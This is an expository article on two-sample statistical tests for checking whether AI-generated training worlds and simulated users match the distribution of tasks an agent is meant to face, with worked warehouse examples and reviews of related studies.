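# Two-sample tests between generated worlds and an intended task distribution

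## Generated worlds, intended tasks and what a two-sample test decides

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure that uses one sample from each of two sources to decide whether there is evidence that the sources differ. Medical researchers use such tests to compare treated patients with untreated ones. The tests have lately become relevant to training AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task by taking actions. Agents often learn in simulated environments, and generative models now produce many of these. A developer may want to know whether the generated environments match the tasks the agent will later face, since a mismatch can affect what the agent learns.

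A *world* here means one environment an agent can act in, including its starting state, the rules for how it changes, and any task and reward. A *generator* is the model or program that produces worlds from random seeds, prompts or both.

### What the generators produce

Interactive video models generate a world frame by frame as an agent moves through it. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presented a Google DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a scene an agent can navigate at 24 frames per second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 in urban Genie 3 worlds and tested it in natural ones, using the language model Gemini to score its attempts. After training, scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100, and on most of the natural ones. Rivas and Kumar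 announced in *Genie 4 is now available* (2026) that a successor, Genie 4, opened to some of Google's paying subscribers on 18 November 2026. It supports about a minute of continuous interaction, and Google DeepMind's page *Genie 4* lists training agents like SIMA as a possible use.

Other generators write software. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with 100 popular domain names and had a language model expand them into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop. For each scenario, the model wrote ten tasks, a database that makes them feasible, tools for an agent to read and change the database, and code that compares the database's state before and after a run. A hundred of these worlds cost about $57 to make. Microsoft's *Echoverse* has only twelve worlds, but they are deeper, and most are working copies of applications such as mail, banking and travel booking.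 *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates a fictional person and a plan for each of their days, then has a coding agent add the resulting files and messages to a simulated computer day by day.

The remaining kind of generator does not need a program to run the world. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines a language world model as a language model that takes a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, and writes what the agent would observe next. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained one on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other systems. Users can steer it with written instructions, for example by asking for a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a single model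 with eight billion parameters simulates the user as well as the tools, and also writes the tasks and judges the outcome.

### Two distributions and the distance between them

Each of these generators produces another world when run again with a new seed or prompt, and it produces some kinds of world more often than others. The *generated distribution*, Q, describes which worlds the generator produces and how often it produces each kind. The *intended distribution*, P, describes which worlds the designer wants to train the agent for and how often each kind should occur. A *reference sample* is a set of worlds that the designer treats as draws from P.

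Suppose a designer is preparing a robot for warehouse work and wants a person in the aisle in 20% of the training worlds. Without her knowing, the generator puts one there in 10%.

A common measure of how far apart P and Q lie is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they share no worlds at all. For a finite number of kinds of world it equals half the sum of the differences,

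TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

If the designer records only whether a person is present, there are two kinds of world, and the distance is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. The distance between the full worlds is at least 0.10, because some event other than "a person is in the aisle" may separate P from Q more sharply. If every generated shelf had a faint flicker and no real shelf did, the two distributions would not overlap and the distance would be 1, even though the flicker might never affect the robot. What the designer records about a world therefore matters as much as the choice of test.

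### What the test decides

The designer cannot see P and Q themselves, only samples from them. A two-sample test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that P = Q, and computes a *p-value*, the probability of a difference between the samples at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The designer fixes a level in advance, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it.

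She can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is a false alarm, in which she rejects although P and Q are the same; the level caps how often this happens. A type II error is a miss, in which she fails to reject although P and Q differ. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size with a given number of worlds, so it equals one minus the probability of a miss. UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests*, a worked guide from the University of Virginia, gives an example with 300 people in each group, where a test at the 5% level detects the difference between 30% and 25% only 28% of the time, so someone who ran that test and found nothing would have learned very little.

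### The permutation test

To compute a p-value for an observed difference, we need to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. There is rarely a formula for this when the samples are worlds, so the *permutation test* estimates it by shuffling the sample labels. Suppose the designer has 200 reference worlds, 38 of which have a person in the aisle, and 200 generated worlds, 21 of which do. The test then proceeds as follows.

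1. Before looking at the data, choose a statistic T that grows as the samples differ. Here T is the absolute difference between the two shares, which comes to 19% − 10.5% = 8.5 percentage points.
2. Pool the 400 worlds and deal them at random into two new groups of 200.
3. Compute T for the new groups.
4. Repeat the last two steps M times, for instance 999.
5. Count the shuffles in which T was at least as large as in the real data. If there were k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / (1 + M).

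In this case, about 24 in every 1,000 shuffles give a gap of 8.5 points or more, so the p-value is close to 0.024 and the designer rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

The added 1 in the formula stands for the original, unshuffled data. Without it the p-value can be zero, and Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that the false alarm rate then exceeds its stated level. The excess is worst when the level is very small, as it has to be for a designer who checks dozens of attributes and corrects for their number. Hemerik and Goeman also warn that the shortcut of using only "balanced" shuffles, where each new group takes exactly half its members from each old one, produces too many false alarms. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, show how to repair tests that use a restricted set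 of shuffles, by composing each shuffle with the inverse of one extra random shuffle from the same set.

Very small samples can make rejection impossible. With three worlds in each sample, the six worlds can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the two groups gives the same absolute difference, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.10.

### Why the worlds must be exchangeable

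Shuffling works because, if P = Q and all the worlds are independent draws, every assignment of labels to worlds is equally likely. The real assignment is then no more likely than any other to rank near the top. This relies on *exchangeability*, which *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) defines as the data having the same distribution in every order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, the hypothesis that a permutation test examines is, strictly, exchangeability. A small p-value may therefore mean that P and Q differ, or only that the worlds within a sample depend on one another.

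Samples from generated worlds are often not independent. *Agent World Model in the Wild* has 640 world states, but each day builds on the previous one, so neighbouring states share most of their content. The 10,000 tasks of Wang and colleagues come in groups of ten that share a database. They also removed near-duplicate scenarios and capped the categories that came up too often, so whether a scenario enters the collection depends on the others already in it.

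Treating related worlds as independent can cause many false alarms. Suppose the warehouse generator makes 20 floor plans and ten worlds from each, and the floor plan alone determines whether there is a person in the aisle. Suppose also that the generator is perfect, and each floor plan has a 20% chance of including a person. The designer has 200 generated worlds but only 20 independent observations. If she shuffles the worlds individually in a test against 200 independent reference worlds, the false alarm rate will be about 40% instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to keep one world per floor plan, which reduces the generated sample to 20.

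When worlds are exchangeable only within groups, the shuffling has to stay within those groups. *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) uses this kind of shuffling and shows that the p-value remains valid. For example, if the designer has deliberately fixed different numbers of day-shift and night-shift worlds in the two samples, she can shuffle worlds only within each shift. The test then compares worlds within each shift and ignores the difference in the proportions of day and night worlds.

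### How many worlds the warehouse example needs

With one yes-or-no attribute, the required sample size follows from a short formula. Select Statistics, a British consultancy, gives it as

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of worlds in each sample, p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. For the warehouse, with shares of 0.20 and 0.10, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196. A table from a Cambridge research unit, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, has 201 for the same case. The formulas differ a little in how they approximate the variance. A permutation test on a yes-or-no attribute is slightly conservative, because many shuffles tie, and the usual correction for this raises the number to 219. About 200 worlds per sample is a fair figure to remember. With 100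 per sample the power drops to roughly one half, and with 50 to less than a third.

The same formula shows how quickly the cost climbs as the difference shrinks.

| Share in P | Share in Q | Total variation distance on this attribute | Worlds per sample for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.15 | 73 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 196 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.05 | 902 |
| 20% | 18% | 0.02 | 6,029 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 2,313 |

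In the last row, the generator produces the feature half as often as it should, as in the warehouse example, but the feature is rare, so the designer needs more than ten times as many worlds to notice the shortfall. Rare features are often the ones that matter for safety.

Reference worlds are usually harder to obtain than generated ones, and a larger generated sample can only partly make up for a small reference sample. Even with an unlimited supply of generated warehouses, the designer would need about 100 reference worlds for 80% power.

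### Three states of knowledge about P

All of this presumes a reference sample. Whether there is one depends on the form in which the designer knows P.

Sometimes she has P as a formula or as the settings of a simulator. If P specifies that 20% of worlds should contain a person, she needs no reference sample. She can compare the generated share with 0.20 in a one-sample test, and about 110 generated worlds then give 80% power. If P is a simulator she can run at will, she can use a Monte Carlo test, which Hemerik and Goeman distinguish from a permutation test. She draws many fresh samples from P, computes the statistic for each, and sees where the generated sample's statistic ranks among them.

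More often P is accessible only through examples, which is the case two-sample tests are designed for. Nobody has a formula for how people talk to an assistant, for example, so simulated users have to be compared with samples of real conversations. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 5,000 real conversations for each of two kinds of task, coding and writing, with conversations from 24 simulators. They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions coincide. On coding tasks the best simulator scored 0.246, while real users compared with other real users scored 0.028. The second score is a baseline for interpreting the first, and informally plays the role of a null distribution in a test. Each simulated conversation starts from the goal of a real one,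 so the two samples are not independent, and a permutation test on them should swap labels only within matched pairs.

A related problem arises when the generator has already used the reference data. For example, Microsoft filled its travel-booking world with real Airbnb listings. A test that used those same listings as the reference sample would find good agreement mostly because the generator had copied them.

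Finally, P may be described only in words. A designer who asks for "realistic warehouses with occasional pedestrians" has specified almost no probabilities and has no worlds to compare with the generated ones. This is common with prompt-driven generators. The SIMA Team, for example, note that they can shift the distribution of an agent's tasks by rewording the prompt of the model that sets them. A two-sample test cannot be applied to a description alone. Someone must first turn the description into claims specific enough to check, or into a reference sample, and either step adds judgements that the description did not contain.

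## What a mismatch does to the trained agent

A difference between P and Q matters if it makes the trained agent worse. To measure the harm directly, the designer would train one agent on P and another on Q, then test both on worlds from P. Without the agent trained on P for comparison, a low score would be hard to interpret, because it may only mean that worlds from P are difficult.

### Facts the agent cannot see in time

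Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a blind corner and cannot tell whether there is a person in the aisle beyond it. Slowing down adds 3 seconds. If the robot keeps its speed and someone is there, it has to make an emergency stop, which adds 20 seconds. The average delay per corner depends on how often there is a person.

| Share of worlds with a person | Always slow down | Never slow down | Better policy |
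|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (P) | 3 s | 4 s | Slow down |
| 10% (Q) | 3 s | 2 s | Keep speed |

A robot trained on Q learns to keep its speed, and in the real warehouse it loses 4 seconds per corner when it could have lost 3 by slowing down. The two policies lose equal time when a person appears in 15% of worlds. If a generator puts a person in 14% of its worlds, the robot therefore learns the wrong policy, even though the generator is only 0.06 from P in total variation distance on this attribute. If the generator puts a person in 60% of its worlds, the robot learns the right policy, although the distance is 0.40.

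If there is a mirror at the corner, the robot can see whether someone is there and slow down only when someone is. That policy is best whether 10%, 20% or 60% of the worlds have a person around the corner.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues gave the general argument in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022). They studied adaptive curricula, which keep choosing the training worlds from which the agent can currently learn most. This moves the training distribution away from P, an effect they call *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) still describes curricula this way. The argument does not depend on why the distribution moved, so it also covers a generator that produces worlds at the wrong frequencies.

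Write θ for the settings of a world and τ for everything the agent has observed and done so far. The value of a policy π at that point is

V(π | τ) ∝ Σ P(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ),

where the sum runs over all settings θ. The first factor is how common the setting is, the second is how likely the agent's history would be in such a world, and the third is what the policy would go on to earn there. Training on Q changes only the first factor. If the history leaves just one setting possible, as the mirror does, the change has no effect on which policy is best. If several settings remain possible, it can. Jiang and colleagues call settings that stay uncertain in this way *aleatoric*.

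The argument assumes that every world possible under P also occurs under Q. It needs this assumption because an agent may fail in a kind of world it has never encountered, even if it can see clearly what is there. The argument also applies only to the best policy, which a real agent may not learn. For example, a robot that has seen a person in the mirror only twice may not have learned to brake.

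One of the paper's experiments shows the second limit in practice. An agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each world, and nothing tells the agent which. The apple is correct in 70% of worlds and gives a reward of 3; the banana gives 10. Always choosing the banana yields an average reward of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, and always choosing the apple yields 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. A curriculum that controlled both the rooms and the correct fruit kept switching which fruit was correct, and its agents did worst. Agents trained on worlds drawn straight from P also did poorly, with a return of about 1.0, because they struggled to get through the rooms. The best agents came from a curriculum that varied the rooms but kept the apple correct in 70% of worlds.

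### How SAMPLR corrects the shift

A designer who holds hidden facts at their true frequencies can no longer give the agent extra practice with the rare ones. SAMPLR, a method from Jiang and colleagues, allows the extra practice and corrects what the agent learns from it. In their main example, a car drives on roads with invisible black ice.

1. The curriculum picks a training world, for instance an unusually icy road.
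2. The agent chooses an action from what it has observed.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state. It then redraws the ice from its probabilities under P, given what has happened so far.
4. The second simulator carries out the action, and the agent learns from the reward and next state that result there.

The agent therefore gets into situations that are rare under P, but learns what follows from them at the frequencies P implies.

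In the test, about 6% of road tiles were icy on average under P. The researchers compared four ways of choosing training roads, with ten runs of each. On tracks with P's mix of ice, the uncorrected curriculum scored 543, sampling directly from P scored 581, a curriculum with the ice held to its true frequency scored 618, and SAMPLR scored 616. The difference between the first two scores is within noise. With ice on 40% of tiles, SAMPLR scored 195 and the next best method scored 95, so the extra practice helped in rare conditions without visibly hurting performance in ordinary ones.

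The uncorrected curriculum showed the agent too little ice, although Jiang and colleagues had warned that a curriculum might show it too much and make it timid. The curriculum favoured worlds where the agent's score seemed to be furthest below the best possible score, and this gap can be larger on ice-free roads because the best possible score is higher there. A designer who knows that her generator is biased may still be wrong about the direction of the bias.

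SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to any state, and it needs P for the hidden facts, or at least an estimate of P from samples, so a prose description alone is not enough.

### DRED and the ShiftGap

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran et al., 2024) measured both the distribution shift and the harm to the agent in the same experiment. The agent searches a gridworld for a goal and sees only the tiles around itself. In the intended worlds, dense moss suggests that the goal is close, and dense lava suggests that it is not. The researchers used 512 levels from this distribution as the reference sample, held back another 2,048 for testing, and trained agents on levels from several sources.

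They defined the *ShiftGap* as the agent's average return on levels as training selects them, minus its average return on the reference levels:

ShiftGap(π) = Σ P_Λ(i) × V_i − (1/|L|) Σ V_i.

The first sum runs over the pool of training levels Λ, where P_Λ(i) is how often training selects level i. The second runs over the reference levels L. V_i is the agent's return in level i. A large positive value means that the agent has learned to do much better in the training levels than in the reference levels.

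In an appendix, they also measured the shift itself. They recorded how often each tile type occurs at each distance from the goal, then computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the training and reference levels.

| Source of training levels | Divergence from reference | ShiftGap | Return on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-DRED: reference levels plus levels from a generative model fitted to them | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
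| EL-DRED: reference levels plus randomly edited levels | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| PLR: reference levels only, with more practice where the agent predicts its return badly | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Uniform: reference levels only, all equally often | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| ACCEL-D: starts from the reference levels, then edits freely | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| DR: random levels | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| ACCEL: edited levels, no reference sample | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
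| RPLR: random levels, selectively replayed | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

VAE-DRED's return was 1.2 times that of PLR, the next best method outside the DRED family. Its lead was wider on unusual levels that still followed the moss-and-lava rule, where it scored 0.74. The next best method outside the family on those levels, training on random levels, scored 0.37.

The agents in the uniform row trained with no shift but still scored well below the best agents. They scored 0.93 on the 512 levels they had practised and 0.67 on new ones, so they had partly memorised the sample. Adding generated levels was worth the small shift it caused in EL-DRED, but not the shift it caused in ACCEL-D. The two methods edit levels in the same way and differ only in that EL-DRED keeps the reference levels frequent early in training.

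Apart from the uniform row, ranking the methods by divergence gives almost the same order as ranking them by test score. However, the researchers knew which features to count because they had built the moss-and-lava rule themselves, and a designer may not know this. Even so, PLR and ACCEL-D have the same divergence and very different returns. PLR only changes how often the agent sees genuine levels, while ACCEL-D introduces levels that can break the rule. The ShiftGap separates these two methods, but it is noisy. Over five runs, RPLR's ShiftGap of 0.18 had a standard deviation of 0.45, and only the two ACCEL variants had a significantly worse ShiftGap than the best method.

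### When the mismatch is in the user

These experiments used small worlds and no language models. For an agent that talks to people, the user is part of the world, and what the user wants or will do next is often the kind of hidden fact Jiang and colleagues had in mind.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with human ones on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, because the simulated customers volunteered information and rarely pushed back. It did worse with four models fine-tuned to imitate users, which the researchers attributed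 to the models' trouble following the task instructions. The people were also playing a role, so real customers may behave differently from them.

That study shows that simulators made the tasks easier, but it did not involve training agents. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with, and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. An assistant trained with a language model told to play a user beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages beat it 58.1% of the time.

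Tests against the role-playing simulator would not have revealed this, because the two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 on them. They scored 72.9 and 82.5 when the fitted simulator played the user. On a separate benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator led by about 13 percentage points in creative writing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. This fits the argument from hidden facts, since the right answer to a mathematics problem depends little on who is asking.

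Matching the training users to the test users does not always help, though. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested agents with every combination of strong users, whose messages arrive whole, and weak users, whose messages lose each sentence with a fixed probability. On a successor to τ-bench, an agent trained with strong users scored 53.9% with strong users and 41.2% with weak users who lost 40% of their sentences. An agent trained with equally weak users scored only 39.2% under the same weak-user conditions. The drop therefore came from weak users being harder to serve rather than from the mismatch, and standard training could not make good use of practice with them. A training method that gave separate credit to each turn of the conversation did benefit from such practice on a second benchmark, so the value of a closer match depends partly on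 how the agent learns.

### Useful training without a match

Wang and colleagues trained agents only in synthetic software worlds that resemble no particular benchmark, using 526 of their 1,000 environments, and the agents still improved on three outside benchmarks. Their eight-billion-parameter agent rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, which tests function calling, from 26.4% to 33.5% on the successor to τ-bench, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services.

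Training can therefore be useful without an exact match. However, the comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much better an agent trained on the benchmarks' own worlds would have done. The mismatch also appears to have hurt performance. The generated worlds contain no cases in which the agent should decline to use a tool, and the agent's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of BFCLv3 that tests for this. Wang and colleagues also attribute the drop to a reward that always encouraged tool use. The agent gained only about one point on the BFCLv3 tasks that needed the most function calls.

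Variety also mattered. Training a smaller agent on ten of the environments made it much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 environments built from existing task collections, produced a better agent for the customer-service benchmark but lowered the BFCLv3 score to 36.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with the customer-service benchmark. If so, training on tasks closer to one intended distribution made the agent worse on another.

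### Departing from P on purpose

A designer may have good reason to make Q differ from P. If a shelf collapses in one warehouse in 10,000, a robot trained on 20,000 worlds drawn from P will see a collapse about twice. To give it more practice, she might put a collapsed shelf in 5% of the training worlds. If the robot can see the shelf in time, the argument of Jiang and colleagues gives no reason to avoid this. If it can't, she risks teaching it to expect collapses far more often than they happen, and needs a correction such as SAMPLR's.

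She may also not know what P is. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on one of four text environments at a time and tested it on the other three. Training and test worlds never overlapped, so the total variation distance was 1 in every pairing, yet some pairings transferred much better than others. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the agent for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a simulated household did, although the household tasks resemble the laboratory ones. Transfer seemed to depend on how much information each state contained and how much planning the tasks required. Four environments are too few to establish that by correlation, but the researchers also intervened by adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to the training states, which improved transfer.

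Even when P is known exactly, an agent can sometimes perform better on P after training in a less noisy world. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) reports cases in which agents trained without random noise in the world's transition rules did better in noisy worlds than agents trained in those same noisy worlds.

If a designer departs from P deliberately, a two-sample test against P will reject given enough worlds, and she learns nothing new from the rejection. She can instead test whether the generator produces the mix she planned, with collapsed shelves in 5% of worlds. To find differences she did not intend, she can shuffle worlds only within each kind, as with the day and night shifts. The frequencies of facts the robot cannot see deserve the strictest comparison, and how much difference to accept in them depends on how close the decision is, as at the blind corner.

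## Turning an interactive world into data for a test

No test can take a warehouse as its input. The designer first has to describe each world by numbers, labels or text, and the test then compares the two samples of descriptions. Such a description is the world's *representation*. Write φ for the procedure that turns a world into its representation, and φ(P) for the distribution of representations when the worlds come from P. If P = Q, then φ(P) = φ(Q). The reverse does not hold, because φ can give different worlds the same description. In terms of the total variation distance,

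TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the designer applies the same procedure to both samples, a description can hide a difference between P and Q but cannot create one. If one person labels the real warehouses from photographs and another labels the generated ones from the generator's files, a test may reject P = Q only because the two people label differently.

### Settings and lists of objects

Some generators are programs with explicit settings, such as aisle width and the number of people. Comparing these settings takes very little computation and shows directly whether the generator uses each value as often as it should under P. But it doesn't show what the program does with those values. If the program drops any person whose starting point falls inside a shelf, the settings will match P even though the worlds contain too few people. Real warehouses have no such settings, so a designer whose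 reference sample consists of real warehouses can't use this representation.

Both real and generated worlds can be described by a list of objects and their attributes. Garcin and colleagues, for example, counted tile types at each distance from the goal. Differences in such a list are easy to interpret, but the list leaves out whatever nobody thought to record. A pallet against the wall and a pallet across the only aisle both appear as "one pallet", although only the second blocks the robot.

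### Embeddings of frames and video

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, video or text, so that similar inputs tend to get similar numbers. With an embedding, the designer doesn't have to choose attributes, but the network's training determines which differences count.

The Fréchet video distance, a common score for video generators, shows how much this can matter. It summarises the embeddings of each sample by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

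d² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½).

In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped real videos to make two distorted sets. In one set, they warped all the frames of a video mildly and in the same way. In the other, they warped each frame slightly less but differently, which produced flicker that people notice easily. The flickering videos got the better (lower) Fréchet Video Distance, 310.52 against 317.10.

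*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces this result to the embedding. In embeddings from I3D, the action-recognition network usually used, features related to appearance account for more of the distance between flickering and real videos than features related to flicker do. In embeddings from another network, VideoMAE-v2, the flicker features account for more. A designer whose robot estimates speed from successive frames would want VideoMAE-v2, but she couldn't learn this from the Fréchet score alone.

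Embeddings of single frames contain no information about motion. Even an ideal embedding of a video covers only what happened in that video, not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Worlds that look alike but respond differently

Suppose two warehouses look identical, but people in one step aside when the robot comes within two metres, while people in the other keep walking. If the robot stands still during the recording, the videos from the two warehouses have the same distribution, so no embedding can separate them. The difference appears only in rollouts where the robot approaches someone.

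*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of difference in learned video models of robot manipulation. The researchers recorded 335 episodes in which a robot or a human hand picked fruit, hung towels, poured water or pulled drawers. They gave each model the first image and the recorded actions, then compared the video it produced with what really happened. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model's video shows a successful grasp. About 40% of the episodes that people controlled were failed attempts, which the researchers included because a model that always predicts success would otherwise seem accurate.

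The best model overall, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 97 out of 100 for keeping the robot's arm in the right place across camera views, but only 60 for getting the physical outcome right. Longer rollouts also exposed more errors. Another model, DreamDojo, scored 51 overall on the first 30 seconds and 27 on whole episodes, which last about two minutes. A designer who records only short rollouts may therefore miss most of the mismatch.

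WorldOracle compares matched pairs of videos, which separates differences in how the worlds change from differences in their starting states. This requires a real recording for every generated rollout. Without such pairs, the designer can run a fixed set of policies in both samples of worlds and compare the rollouts, but the comparison covers only the actions those policies take. A random policy can produce any sequence of actions, but with four actions available at each step, it produces a particular sequence of 20 only about once in a trillion attempts. The test would therefore almost certainly miss a difference that appears only after that sequence. An agent in training may find the sequence much sooner if it earns a reward.

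### Returns and behaviour

The designer can reduce each rollout further, to the policy's return or to a few facts about its behaviour, such as how often it brakes. Returns are closer to what she cares about than pixels are. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that visual realism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful world model, since a convincing video can still violate the dynamics that a robot's controller relies on. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that commercial video models such as Veo 3.1 had the best visual quality but did badly on physical dynamics. Yet *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that many benchmarks still give most weight to the quality of the video or other output.

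A return is also a single number, so very different worlds can produce the same return. At the blind corner, a robot that always slows down loses the same amount of time however often a person is there, so the generator's error does not show up in its returns, though it can in those of a robot that never slows down. Likewise, a policy too weak to finish any task will score zero everywhere. It is therefore safer to use several policies that differ in style and ability, and to record some behaviour along with the return.

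### How raw text hid the gap between real and simulated users

The comparison of user simulators by Mehri and colleagues shows how much the choice of representation can change a result. Of their 24 simulators, 22 were general-purpose language models and two were trained specifically to imitate users.

1. Take 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with AI assistants.
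2. Give each simulator the user's goal from each real conversation, and let it talk to a fixed assistant.
3. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated, under six facets. Four cover the user's requests, responses to the assistant, background information and communication style. The other two use standard schemes for labelling what each message does, such as informing or agreeing.
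4. Turn each description into an embedding, and sort the real and simulated embeddings together into 500 clusters.
5. Compute the share of real conversations in each cluster c, written P̂(c), and the share of simulated ones, Q̂(c).

They compared the two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P̂ ‖ Q̂) = Σ P̂(c) log [P̂(c) / Q̂(c)].

This is large when the simulator rarely shows behaviour that is common among real users. Swapping P̂ and Q̂ gives a measure that is large when the simulator shows behaviour that real users rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) combines both kinds of error. With M as the average of P̂ and Q̂, it is

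JS = ½ KL(P̂ ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q̂ ‖ M),

and with natural logarithms it cannot exceed 0.69.

As a baseline, the researchers matched each real conversation with another real conversation with a similar goal but a different user. They also repeated the main comparison using embeddings of the raw conversations instead of the descriptions.

| Compared with real users | Coding, described behaviour | Coding, raw text | Writing, described behaviour |
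|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | – | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.059 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.054 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.170 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.042 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.149 | 0.660 |

On coding tasks, comparing raw text instead of described behaviour made the gap between simulated and real users look about four times smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro and ten times smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5. It also changed the ranking, with UserLM-8b last of 24 simulators on raw text but seventh on described behaviour. Mehri and colleagues attribute the low scores to overlap in wording and content. Such overlap is expected, because raw text mostly reflects what a conversation is about and each simulator had been given a real user's goal. The descriptions showed differences in manner. Gemini's simulated users often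 greeted and thanked the assistant, while real users were more often terse.

The model that writes the descriptions could introduce differences of its own, so a larger gap is not necessarily a more accurate one. Still, some evidence supports the descriptions. Fifteen people looked at sets of three, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time. The simulators' ranking also changed little with other embedding models, clustering methods or numbers of clusters. This evidence doesn't show that the six facets are the ones that matter for training an assistant.

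Chance alone produces some divergence. Two independent samples of 5,000 conversations from the same source, sorted into 500 clusters, would have a JS divergence of about 0.025, so the real-against-real baseline may be almost entirely sampling noise. With 500 conversations in each sample, chance would produce nearly 0.3, more than the best simulator's score. The baseline also depends on the representation. On one of the two message-labelling schemes, real coding users differed from other real users by 0.321, which might be mistaken for a poor simulator's score.

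A designer can build the same kind of baseline for worlds by splitting her reference sample in two, as long as all the samples she compares are the same size.

### Each world is itself a random process

If the designer runs the same policy twice in one world, she usually gets two different rollouts, because people move unpredictably and the policy may act at random. Her data therefore have two levels, with worlds drawn from the generator and rollouts drawn from each world.

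Suppose that each rollout in an intended warehouse has an independent 20% chance of a person in the aisle. In a fifth of the generator's warehouses there is always a person in the aisle, and in the rest there never is. With one rollout per world, both sources show a person 20% of the time, and no test can tell them apart. With two rollouts per world, a test can detect the difference, because two rollouts of the same intended warehouse sometimes disagree about whether a person is there, while two rollouts of the same generated warehouse never do.

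| Runs with a person, out of two | Intended worlds | Generated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4% | 20% |
| One | 32% | 0% |
| Neither | 64% | 80% |

The total variation distance is 0 with one rollout and 0.32 with two. A robot that trains for many runs in each generated warehouse could learn to check the aisle once and rely on that result in later runs, which would be a mistake in the real warehouse.

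### Tests for trajectories

A rollout is a sequence over time, and some tests treat the whole sequence as one observation. Wynne and Duncan (2020), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data*, compare samples of functions, such as the robot's speed over a minute. A kernel scores how similar two functions are, in the simplest case using the squared gap between the curves, added up over time. If the recordings have irregular time points, the analyst can first fit a smooth curve to each one. The test then compares the average similarity within each sample to the average similarity between the two samples. The permutation test needs no change, because it shuffles whole functions. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026), a later paper on functional data, also relies on shuffling whole functions.

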